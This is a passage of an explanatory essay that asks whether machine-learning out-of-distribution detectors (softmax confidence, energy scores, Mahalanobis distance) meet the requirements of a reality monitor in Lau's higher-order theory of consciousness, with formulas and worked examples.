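# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detectors as candidate reality monitors

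## What a reality monitor has to do, and what an anomaly detector does

Perceptual reality monitoring theory, developed by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, holds that a perceptual state is conscious when a mechanism in the same brain marks it as a reliable reflection of the world at that moment. Out-of-distribution detectors and anomaly detectors are machine learning tools that compute a number for each input to a model. Engineers use this number to decide whether to trust the model's output for that input.

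Reality monitors and anomaly detectors appear to do the same kind of work, since each checks a process whose results might be wrong. If the resemblance is real, ordinary software already contains a component that the theory treats as central to consciousness. The theory has several competitors. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain, and other theories locate it in sensory activity alone, with no monitor. But we can ask whether a detector does a reality monitor's job without settling which theory is right or whether a machine could be conscious.

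### Why perception needs a monitor

Lau's theory is a higher-order theory of consciousness. Higher-order theories start from the idea that someone who is totally unaware of perceiving an apple does not consciously perceive it. On these theories, being aware of a perception means representing it, so consciousness requires two layers of representation. A first-order representation is an internal state that represents something in the world, such as neural activity that represents a red dot. A higher-order representation, or metarepresentation, represents another internal state of the same system.

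Lau's version differs in giving the second layer a practical job, which arises because neurons fire for many reasons besides the presence of the thing they usually represent. Michel gives three cases in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*. The first is noise. Neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire spontaneously, at rates as high as those a real face produces. The second is working memory. When people are asked to remember five objects and their positions, researchers can still read both off activity in visual areas for ten seconds after the picture is removed. The third is expectation, which can activate the representation of a stimulus before the stimulus arrives.

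In each case, a brain that accepted its own sensory activity as accurate would form a false belief, either that a face is present when it is not or that a picture is still on the screen when it disappeared some time ago. Two neural events can therefore have much the same content but need different treatment. A reality monitor is the mechanism that sorts them, by judging whether a first-order perceptual state reliably reflects the world now or comes from noise, memory, expectation or imagination. Michel also calls it the discriminator, a term from generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning design that inspired the theory.

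### Inputs and cues

Some signals never reach the monitor, either because they are too weak or too brief or because they have no route to it. Retinal ganglion cells, for instance, send it nothing directly. The signals that do reach it have either an external or an internal cause, and the internal ones are either random noise or top-down activity such as imagery and memory. Michel describes the monitor's main function as stopping internally generated signals from affecting belief and behaviour in ways that only externally caused signals should.

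A signal isn't marked with its source, so the monitor has to infer the source from cues. Michel thinks the most important cue is perhaps the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far current activity stands out from the average level of noise. The absolute amount of activity would be a poor guide, because it depends on the condition of the sensory system as well as on the stimulus. To use the ratio, the monitor needs an estimate of the noise, but measuring noise everywhere in the perceptual system is probably impossible, so Michel suggests that the monitor relies on assumptions about it. Wrong assumptions would lead to wrong judgments, which is how advocates of the theory explain several oddities of human vision.

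A reality monitor could probably get quite far using signal strength alone. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Perceptual reality monitoring*, gather evidence that imagined scenes activate visual cortex more weakly than seen ones and with less precise content. This may be because signals from the eye drive neurons to fire, while signals from higher areas mostly adjust firing that is already under way. Yet some people with extremely vivid mental imagery still experience it as imagined, and people often correctly judge very faint stimuli to be real.

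A second cue is voluntary control. Someone choosing a couch can picture it in the living room and change its colour and position at will, but they can't do this to a couch they are looking at. A signal that changes with one's intentions is therefore more likely to be self-generated. This cue is also imperfect, because people also control what they perceive by moving their eyes and shifting their attention, and some mental images are involuntary but still not mistaken for something seen.

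Predictability, the third cue, is the most awkward because it can indicate either imagination or perception. A person who decides to imagine an elephant can predict what will appear. But the seen world also generally fits the brain's model of how things behave, and a real scene, unlike an imagined one, shifts predictably when the eyes move. Michel thinks that internal signals nobody summoned are usually less predictable than external ones. The monitor would therefore need to interpret predictability together with whether the person is trying to imagine something.

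Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that no single factor is enough to identify the source, and that higher-level circuits must weigh several. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) reports that a later experiment by Dijkstra's group showed that deciding whether a stimulus is present or merely imagined depends on specific signals in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region, and that higher regions monitor these signals. This is the two-level arrangement the theory needs. The experiment gives weaker support to the claim about consciousness, because a decision made at an experimenter's request may not be the automatic process the theory describes.

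### The output, and the belief that follows

Michel's main hypothesis about the monitor's output uses the idea of a pointer from computing. A pointer is a symbol that gives the address where some information is stored, without copying the information. If today's date is stored at address 100, a program can look it up by following a pointer to 100. Similarly, if activity at neural address 101 represents a red dot, the monitor produces a pointer to 101 together with a verdict, which Michel puts into words as "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". The monitor doesn't have to build a second representation of the red dot. The pointer and verdict together form a reality tag, which is an output attached to a particular first-order state, with information about how far to rely on that state.

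Some details of this process are unsettled, including how a reality monitor decides which representations to tag as real. *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness* questions a version of the theory in which a slow, winner-take-all process tags only one first-order representation as real.

The tag goes to a consumer system, which in the theory is a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions. When that system follows the pointer, the person acquires a strong disposition to believe that they are seeing a red dot. Michel calls the disposition stubborn because it survives contrary beliefs. In *Is consciousness a battle between your beliefs and perceptions?*, Lau gives the example of a magic show in which the performer vanishes. Everyone in the audience knows that the performer is probably hiding somewhere, but it still looks as if the performer has disappeared.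 Their knowledge can stop them from concluding that the performer has ceased to exist, but it cannot remove the appearance or the pull towards believing it.

Michel applies the same idea to an imaginary robot with colour sensors, a discriminator and a rational belief system. If the discriminator tagged a burst of sensor noise as real, the robot would have an urge to believe that something red was there, even if it knew, and could report, that nothing red was there. A signal without the tag would produce no perceptual belief. The theory uses this same difference to separate conscious from unconscious perception. A state is conscious when the monitor sends the belief system a pointer to it. If a fault kept the red-dot activity from activating the monitor, the person would still process the dot but would not be aware of seeing it.

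*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Lau and Passingham (2006) that bears on whether consciousness depends on a step of this sort. Participants had to tell shapes apart while a second image, the mask, interfered with their view, and on each trial they indicated whether they had seen the shape or guessed. They were equally accurate in two masking conditions but reported seeing the shape more often in one than in the other. This suggests that how well visual information serves the task does not determine whether people report seeing something, and that some further process is involved. A monitor is one candidate. The result does not show how such a monitor would work, and Michel claims only preliminary evidence for the pointers, from work on the prefrontal cortex.

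### From the theory to five requirements

Butlin and colleagues are nineteen researchers who turned several theories of consciousness into a checklist for AI systems. They assume, while acknowledging that this is disputed, that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Each item on the list is called an indicator. No single indicator settles whether a system is conscious, but in their view a system with more of them is more likely to be. Three of the indicators they derive from higher-order theories, which are labeled with the prefix HOT, describe a reality monitor and the parts of the system around it.

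HOT-1 is "Generative, top-down or noisy perception modules". It is included because a monitor exists to tell apart different origins of perceptual activity, so there must be more than one origin. HOT-2 is "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise", where "metacognitive" means directed at the system's own states. The group regards HOT-2 as the main necessary condition in these theories.

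HOT-3 requires the consumer of the monitor's output to be "Agency guided by a general belief-formation and action selection system", with a strong disposition to update beliefs to match that output. Butlin and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that conscious experience has a certain force. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines go on looking unequal to people who know they are equal. The second is that a label means "real" because the whole system tends to treat the labelled content as real when it decides what to do. On this view, a label that nothing relies on is not yet a reality tag. The belief system must also be general, in the sense that any belief can in principle bear on any other.

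(A fourth indicator, HOT-4, is about why experiences feel the way they do, and has little to do with monitoring.)

The wording of the indicators matters when we assess software. HOT-1 uses "or", so random noise inside the perception modules is enough to satisfy it. HOT-2 mentions only noise, whereas Michel's monitor must also deal with memory and expectation, which are far more orderly. A device that filtered out random static but classified every vivid memory as current perception would nearly satisfy HOT-2 as worded, yet fail at much of what Michel's monitor has to do. HOT-2 also doesn't mention a pointer, although Butlin and colleagues explain in the accompanying discussion that the monitor's outputs label first-order states.

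Taken together, the chapter and the indicators yield five requirements for a reality monitor in the theory's sense:

- **Object.** The verdict concerns a first-order state of the system, and not only the input that the system received.
- **Sources.** First-order states of that kind can arise in more than one way: from the world, or from noise, memory, expectation or imagination.
- **Tracking.** The verdict varies with how reliable the state is as a guide to the world now. It can be wrong sometimes, as the human monitor is.
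- **Reference.** The verdict is tied to the particular state judged, so that whatever uses it can find that state among others.
- **Use.** The verdict governs what a general system for belief and action relies on, and other beliefs cannot cancel it.

The last clause means that other beliefs cannot cancel the verdict or its pull, as at the magic show, though they can still determine what the person concludes really happened. The requirements differ in how well the literature supports them. The sources, tracking and use requirements correspond to HOT-1, HOT-2 and HOT-3, and the object requirement follows from the basic idea of a higher-order theory. The reference requirement relies on Michel's pointers, which are the most speculative part of the account, although any monitor that faces several states at once will need some way to keep its verdicts separate.

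A device can meet some of these requirements but not others. For example, a camera's self-test might report a stuck pixel and its position. The report is about the camera's own condition, changes with that condition, and identifies the faulty pixel, but the camera has no beliefs for the report to govern.

### What an anomaly detector does

Anomaly detectors were developed for a more mundane problem. A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, or classes. This training doesn't prepare it for inputs that belong to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject the selfies, but by default it will label each one as some dish. Errors are more dangerous in a self-driving car, where the hope is that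 the system will detect a scene unlike anything in its training and hand control to the driver.

Most of these classifiers are neural networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides such a network into two parts. The first and much larger part turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called features, which are the activations of the last layer before the output. The second part turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit is the network's prediction. The softmax function rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, so that people can read them as probabilities. If anything in such a network serves as a first-order representation, the features are an obvious candidate.

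A detector assigns each input a single number, called an anomaly score. Here a higher score means a more unusual input, though some published scores use the opposite convention. Engineers choose a threshold, and the detector flags every input whose score exceeds it. The score may come from the logits, the features, or a separate model of the training data.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the data the model was trained on. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution, or familiar. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and group the problem with several older ones. Anomaly detection proper starts with a definition of what is normal, such as hotdogs for a "not-hotdog" detector, and treats everything else as an anomaly. Outlier detection takes a complete collection and picks out the members that differ markedly from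 the rest. All of these are novelty detection in the broad sense of distinguishing inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't, although Yang and colleagues use that term only for detecting new categories.

Inputs can depart from the training data in two main ways. Covariate shift changes how things look while the categories stay the same, and semantic shift introduces categories that were not in the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each. A vision system working at night faces covariate shift because familiar objects appear in different light, and a system shown a bicycle for the first time faces semantic shift. More formally, if X is the input and Y its label, covariate shift changes only the distribution of X, while semantic shift changes the distribution of Y and, with it, that of X.

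The two kinds of shift call for different responses. Most engineers want a classifier to keep recognising cars after dark and to withhold an answer only when shown a bicycle, so mainstream OOD detection aims at semantic shift. But a hospital may want a model that reads medical images to refuse any input that differs from its training data in any way. To cover such cases, Yang and colleagues offer a second definition, on which detectors should find inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The right answer then depends partly on what the designers want, whereas whether a neural state reflects a red dot does not depend on anyone's purposes in that way.

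### How researchers grade a detector

To test a detector, researchers give it a set of familiar inputs and a set of OOD inputs and look at how well the scores separate them. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The area has a plainer meaning, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) states exactly. For a familiar input x and an OOD input x′, each picked at random,

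$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x') > s(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(s(x') = s(x)\big)$$

where s is the score. It is the probability that the score ranks the OOD input above the familiar one, with ties counting half. Suppose two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.9. Of the four possible pairs, three are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score that ranked at random would get 0.5.

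AUROC covers all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95). This metric has two versions, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. *MorphSNN* (2026) treats OOD inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs.

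The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely. If a detector scores 90 of 100 OOD inputs above all 100 familiar inputs and the other ten below all of them, its AUROC is a respectable 0.9. The first version of FPR95 is 10%, because only the ten low-scoring OOD inputs are missed. The second is 100%, because catching 95 OOD inputs requires a threshold so low that every familiar input is flagged too.

Real detectors show milder forms of the same problem. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses the second version to compare detectors for agents that learn by trial and error. Three of the detectors did poorly overall at the 95% threshold, even though their AUROC remained useful for particular kinds of anomaly. Li and colleagues used the first version to test fourteen image classifiers, with ImageNet as the familiar data. Scores based on logits had an average FPR95 above 60%, so most OOD images passed as familiar.

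All of these measures grade a detector on whether it sorts inputs correctly by origin, whereas a reality monitor has to sort percepts by whether they are real. When a traveller sees a pangolin for the first time, close up and in good light, a detector of semantic shift should flag the unfamiliar animal, but a reality monitor should tag the percept as real. The monitor should withhold that tag when face-selective neurons fire with no face present. Their firing pattern may be entirely familiar, in which case a detector that flags only unfamiliar patterns would miss it.

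These cases do not rule out using a detector as a monitor. A score designed for one purpose may work for another, and many scores are computed from the features, so in one sense they already assess an internal state. But an ordinary classifier with no internal randomness always produces the same features from the same input. It has no spontaneous firing, and no memory or expectation that could put a dog into its features, so a monitor would have little to sort. Within machine learning, Li and colleagues object that neither logit-based nor feature-based scores measure whether the input comes from a different distribution. Logit-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which familiar label to assign, and feature-based scores measure whether the features lie far from those seen in training. Does either kind of score come closer to measuring the reliability of a perceptual state, and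 does either meet any of the five requirements?

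## Scores read from a classifier's outputs: softmax confidence and energy

The simplest detectors need only the logits that a classifier already produces. For an input x with logits f₁(x) to f_K(x), one for each of K classes, the softmax probabilities are:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The maximum softmax probability, or softmax confidence, is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.997, its softmax confidence is 0.997. A detector based on this score flags any input that scores below a threshold.

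In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed softmax confidence as a baseline for detecting both inputs that a classifier gets wrong and inputs from a different distribution. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, softmax confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, and CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The method did much worse when the out-of-distribution inputs resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, softmax confidence separated newspaper text from weblogs with an AUROC of only 0.61.

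The confidence scores were much too high to be read as probabilities. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 86% on the digits it misclassified. Detection still worked because confidence was usually even higher on the digits it classified correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high scores to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into near certainty. With only two labels, a logit lead of 3 gives 95% confidence, and a lead of 6 gives 99.8%.

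### What softmax discards

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels out. The logits (10, 4, 2) and (6, 0, −2) therefore produce identical probabilities, because the largest logit exceeds the other two by 6 and 8 in both sets. The confidence is about 0.997 for both, although every logit in the first set is larger by 4.

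Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size. They call it the energy, a term from physics:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

T is a constant called the temperature, which can be 1. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is usually close to minus the largest logit. High energy marks an input as unusual. The two sets of logits above have energies of −10.003 and −6.003, so energy distinguishes them even though their softmax confidence is the same.

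Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability, with T = 1, shows how the scores are related:

$$\log \max_i p_i(x) = f_{\max}(x) + E(x)$$

Here f_max is the largest logit. In the example, 10 − 10.003 and 6 − 6.003 both equal −0.003, the logarithm of 0.997. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher f_max and a lower E, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with a picture of a house number, a kind of image the classifier had never learned to label. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, switching from softmax confidence to energy cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51% to 33% across six datasets. The AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919.

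Softmax confidence and energy can disagree about the same input. Suppose a classifier scores two breeds of dog equally, giving logits of (10, 10, 2). Softmax confidence drops to 0.5, which makes the input look doubtful. The energy also drops, to −10.693, which makes the input look more familiar than the one with a clear winner. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) attributes this to a difference of sign, since close rivals count against an input in softmax confidence but in its favour in energy. The paper also compared both scores with the largest logit alone, and the three scores ranked in a different order on each of three networks.

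Liu and colleagues argue that energy, which depends on the size of the logits, is theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs, meaning how common such inputs are in the training distribution. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, because it rewards a network for giving the right label a high softmax probability, and softmax ignores anything added equally to all the logits. A network could therefore add the same amount to all of an image's logits, changing the energy without affecting the training loss. In practice, training tends to push up the correct logit for each familiar image, which lowers the energy.

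The size of the effect depends on the training recipe. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in how they were trained. Recipes that blend two training images or paste part of one into another narrowed the range of the largest logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

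### Temperature scaling and calibration

A classifier's confidence is calibrated when it matches the classifier's accuracy. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of the time were often poorly calibrated. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 16.5% for a 110-layer network on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100.

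Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the T that works best on labelled examples held back from training. This reduced the network's calibration error to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling does not restore the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. With T = 2, the logits (10, 4, 2) and (6, 0, −2) become (5, 2, 1) and (3, 0, −1), and the confidence is 0.936 in both cases. Scaling can still help a detector because it changes how much the weaker labels count. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, an early detector that combined temperature scaling with small changes to the input. In its headline result, ODIN reduced the share of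 unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the network's later inputs. Without that assumption, calibration guarantees nothing, because it is an average over one population of inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, a classifier of cats and dogs is given an aeroplane. It will be wrong about every aeroplane, whatever its confidence and however well calibrated it is on cats and dogs. A reality monitor tuned only on ordinary perception would have the same weakness, since it is meant to catch cases where perception is not ordinary.

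### Overconfidence far from the training data

In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are very common, softmax confidence can approach 100% on inputs that are nothing like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero.

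The proof follows an input as it moves away from the data:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves.
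3. From then on, each logit changes at its own constant rate. The one with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others without limit.
4. Softmax depends exponentially on the size of that lead, so the leading label's probability tends to 1. With two labels, a lead of 10 already gives 99.995%.

The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two logits depend on the input in the same way within a region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by a constant only delays the rise in confidence. Energy has the same problem. Wherever the largest logit keeps rising, energy falls without limit, so the input looks more familiar as it moves further from the training data.

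The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. It does show that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes confidence fall with distance. Confidence does fall with distance in other designs, such as radial basis function networks, where each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all of these examples, every logit is close to zero, so the classifier spreads its probability almost evenly over the labels.

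Hein and colleagues proposed two changes to training to fix this. The simpler one adds noise images to the training set and penalises the network for being confident about them. The other searches near each noise image for the version that makes the network most confident, and penalises that confidence. This second method greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with little change in accuracy on the original task.

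Liu and colleagues later did something similar with energy, training the network to keep the energy of familiar images below one limit and that of a large collection of unrelated photographs above another. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted 3.3% of unfamiliar test images as familiar, compared with 8.5% for an earlier method that trained softmax confidence on outliers. However, Li and colleagues found that training on outliers made a network over 10% less accurate on familiar objects with a changed appearance. All these methods train the classifier to give less confident outputs on certain inputs, without adding anything that checks the classifier.

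### Where the scores stand now

Softmax confidence is still widely used as a baseline, according to *TriScore* (2026), and energy still clearly beats it on small images. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, with a ReLU network and the 95% threshold, softmax confidence accepted 58% of unfamiliar images and energy accepted 36%. The gap was similar with three other activation functions.

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the advantage is less dependable. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.760 with softmax confidence and 0.759 with energy on test sets that resemble ImageNet. On test sets that differ more from ImageNet, energy had an AUROC of 0.895 with the same network, but only 0.790 with a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier.

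A harder test uses labeling mistakes in ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 ImageNet validation images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a photograph of a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. These images come from the same source as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. The table shows results for four of the paper's eight classifiers. FPR95 here is the share of the 655 images that pass as familiar.

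| Classifier | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 85.8% | 88.9% | 0.718 | 0.715 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 70.8% | 0.737 | 0.716 |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 67.2% | 0.744 | 0.689 |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 70.8% | 0.753 | 0.792 |

Energy had the better FPR95 on seven of the eight classifiers but the better AUROC on only three, so which score is better depends on the measure. Both scores let most of the images through, as did the other 19 detectors in the study. The lowest FPR95 for any combination of detector and classifier was 64.4%.

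Krumpl and colleagues also found no detector that was best for every network. In their comparison of 21 detectors, softmax confidence ranked low on average. The pairing of detector and network accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the detector or the network did alone. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly.

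### What the scores judge

Both scores arguably meet the object requirement, which is that the verdict concern an internal state and not only the input. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so the input affects both scores only through the features. If an engineer altered the features while the image stayed the same, the scores would generally change.

A number can depend on a state without being about that state. A thermometer's reading depends on the height of its mercury, but it is about the temperature of the room. Similarly, a probability of 0.997 for "dog" is about what the picture shows. The probability measures how strongly the classifier favors one label over the others, and energy measures the total support for all the labels. The detector only compares the score with a threshold that engineers chose in advance. Neither score involves a separate process that assesses how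 far to rely on the features.

Calibration alone doesn't seem enough to make softmax confidence a reality monitor. A calibrated confidence of 0.8 means that the answer has an 80% chance of being right, at least on familiar data, so it could be taken for a judgment of reliability. But the strength of many signals also correlates with their accuracy, and Michel treats signal strength as a cue for the monitor to use, not as the monitor itself.

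The cue Michel has in mind is the signal-to-noise ratio, which neither score quite measures. Energy is closer to the absolute amount of activity, and it varies with how the network was trained. Softmax confidence is relative, but it compares one label with the other labels, and one label can score well above the others even if the signal doesn't stand out from the noise. If noise inside a network happened to produce the features of a dog, both scores would be the same as for a real dog.

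The scores also miss many changes in the features from which the logits are computed. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. *CORE* (2026) calls this a fundamental blind spot of logit-based scores, though it also found these scores more consistent across network designs than other kinds of score.

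The reference requirement, that the verdict be tied to the particular state it judges, is easy to meet when there is only one candidate. An ordinary classifier forms one set of features per image, so the score must come from that set. The requirement is harder to meet when an image contains several objects. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply produce unusually high uncertainty, even though the classifier may represent each object well. The score doesn't indicate which object, if any, caused the uncertainty.

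Some detectors do score individual parts of an image. For classifiers that match images to text, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a score that adds the highest softmax value from any patch to the value for the whole image. It gave the lowest FPR95 on four of eight such models, but it is a single number and doesn't show which patch supplied the highest value. Softmax confidence comes with the winning label, but that label names a category, so it can't distinguish two dogs in the same picture. Energy sums over all the labels, so it doesn't single out any of them.

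## Distance from familiar internal features: the Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score uses a classifier's internal features instead of its logits. It measures how far an input's features lie from those the training images produced, so it can detect changes that leave every logit the same. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, designed it to work with existing classifiers without retraining them.

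To set it up, engineers run the training images through the network and record the features z of each one, usually from the last layer before the logits. They average the features of each class c to get a class mean μ_c, then compute one covariance matrix S for all the classes together:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

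Here N_c is the number of images in class c and N is the total. S describes how widely the features spread around their class means and which features vary together. The anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from the nearest class mean, in units set by S:

$$M(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top S^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the square of the number of standard deviations between z and the mean. The same gap therefore adds more to the distance in a direction where familiar features hardly vary.

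The method models each class as a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, and gives every class the same covariance, or shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that if the features z in each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance S, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The term zᵀS⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels from those probabilities. Softmax therefore compares the classes with each other but doesn't measure how far an input is from all of them, as the Mahalanobis score does.

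The link doesn't prove that a softmax classifier has Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues conclude only that it might. As further support, they labelled each test image with the class whose mean was nearest and matched the original classifier's accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, whose means are (0, 0) and (6, 0). Let S be diag(4, 0.25), so the features vary independently within each class, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5.

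The point (3, 0) lies exactly between the classes, 1.5 standard deviations from each mean, so it scores 2.25. About a third of the members of a Gaussian class lie at least that far from their own mean, and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar points would be a little over 5. A detector with that threshold would accept this point as normal, even though the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5 and can only guess.

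The point (0, 2) is just 2 units from the first mean, but in the narrow direction that is 4 standard deviations, so it scores 16. Only about one member of the class in 3,000 lies so far out. Its squared distance from the second mean is 36/4 + 4/0.25 = 25, and the probability of the first class depends on the difference between the two distances:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(25-16)/2}} \approx 0.99$$

The detector flags this point, although the classifier is almost certain of its label. Typicality and reliability come apart in both directions.

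The 0.99 applies only if the input belongs to one of the two classes. An input at (0, 2) scores 16 whether it is a picture of something else or of an object of the first class in odd lighting that shifted only the second feature. The detector would be right to flag the first picture, but flagging the second would be a false alarm because its label would be correct.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on a mixture of clear handwritten digits and ambiguous ones that could pass for more than one number. They then fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and found that the ambiguous digits were about as typical under these Gaussians as the clear ones.

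### Variants and how well they work

Early layers of a network carry information about texture that later layers may drop, so Lee and colleagues computed the score at several layers and took a weighted sum. They also changed each image slightly to bring its features closer to the nearest class mean. In one test, they gave a CIFAR-10 classifier unfamiliar pictures of house numbers. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence accepted 67.5% of the house numbers. The Mahalanobis score accepted 45.5% using the final features alone and 3.6% with the combined layers and altered images.

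Much of that gain depended on choosing the layer weights with the same kind of unfamiliar images used in the test. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 of them, along with 1,000 familiar images. When they replaced the unfamiliar images with adversarial ones, which are altered to fool a classifier, the share of unfamiliar test images accepted as familiar rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) likewise warns that weights tuned on one kind of unfamiliar data may not suit another.

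Another variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, deals with directions in feature space that don't help to tell classes apart. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that only about 120 directions in a CIFAR-100 classifier separated familiar images from CIFAR-10 images. The remaining directions added similar amounts to both scores and drowned out the difference. Their remedy subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, whatever their class:

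$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(z) = \mathrm{MD}_c(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

The score is the smallest relative Mahalanobis distance across the classes, RMD_c = MD_c − MD₀, where MD_c is the squared distance from class c and MD₀ is the squared distance from the overall Gaussian. Using this score raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810.

In the worked example, the overall Gaussian has mean (3, 0) and covariance diag(13, 0.25), because the gap between the classes adds 9 to the variance of the first feature. The midpoint still scores 2.25, but (0, 2) now scores 16 − 16.69 = −0.69, so the order of the two points flips. The second feature cancels out, so even (0, 20) would score −0.69, the same as the first class mean.

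Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid the Gaussian assumption. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales every feature vector to length 1 and scores an input by its distance from the k-th closest training vector.

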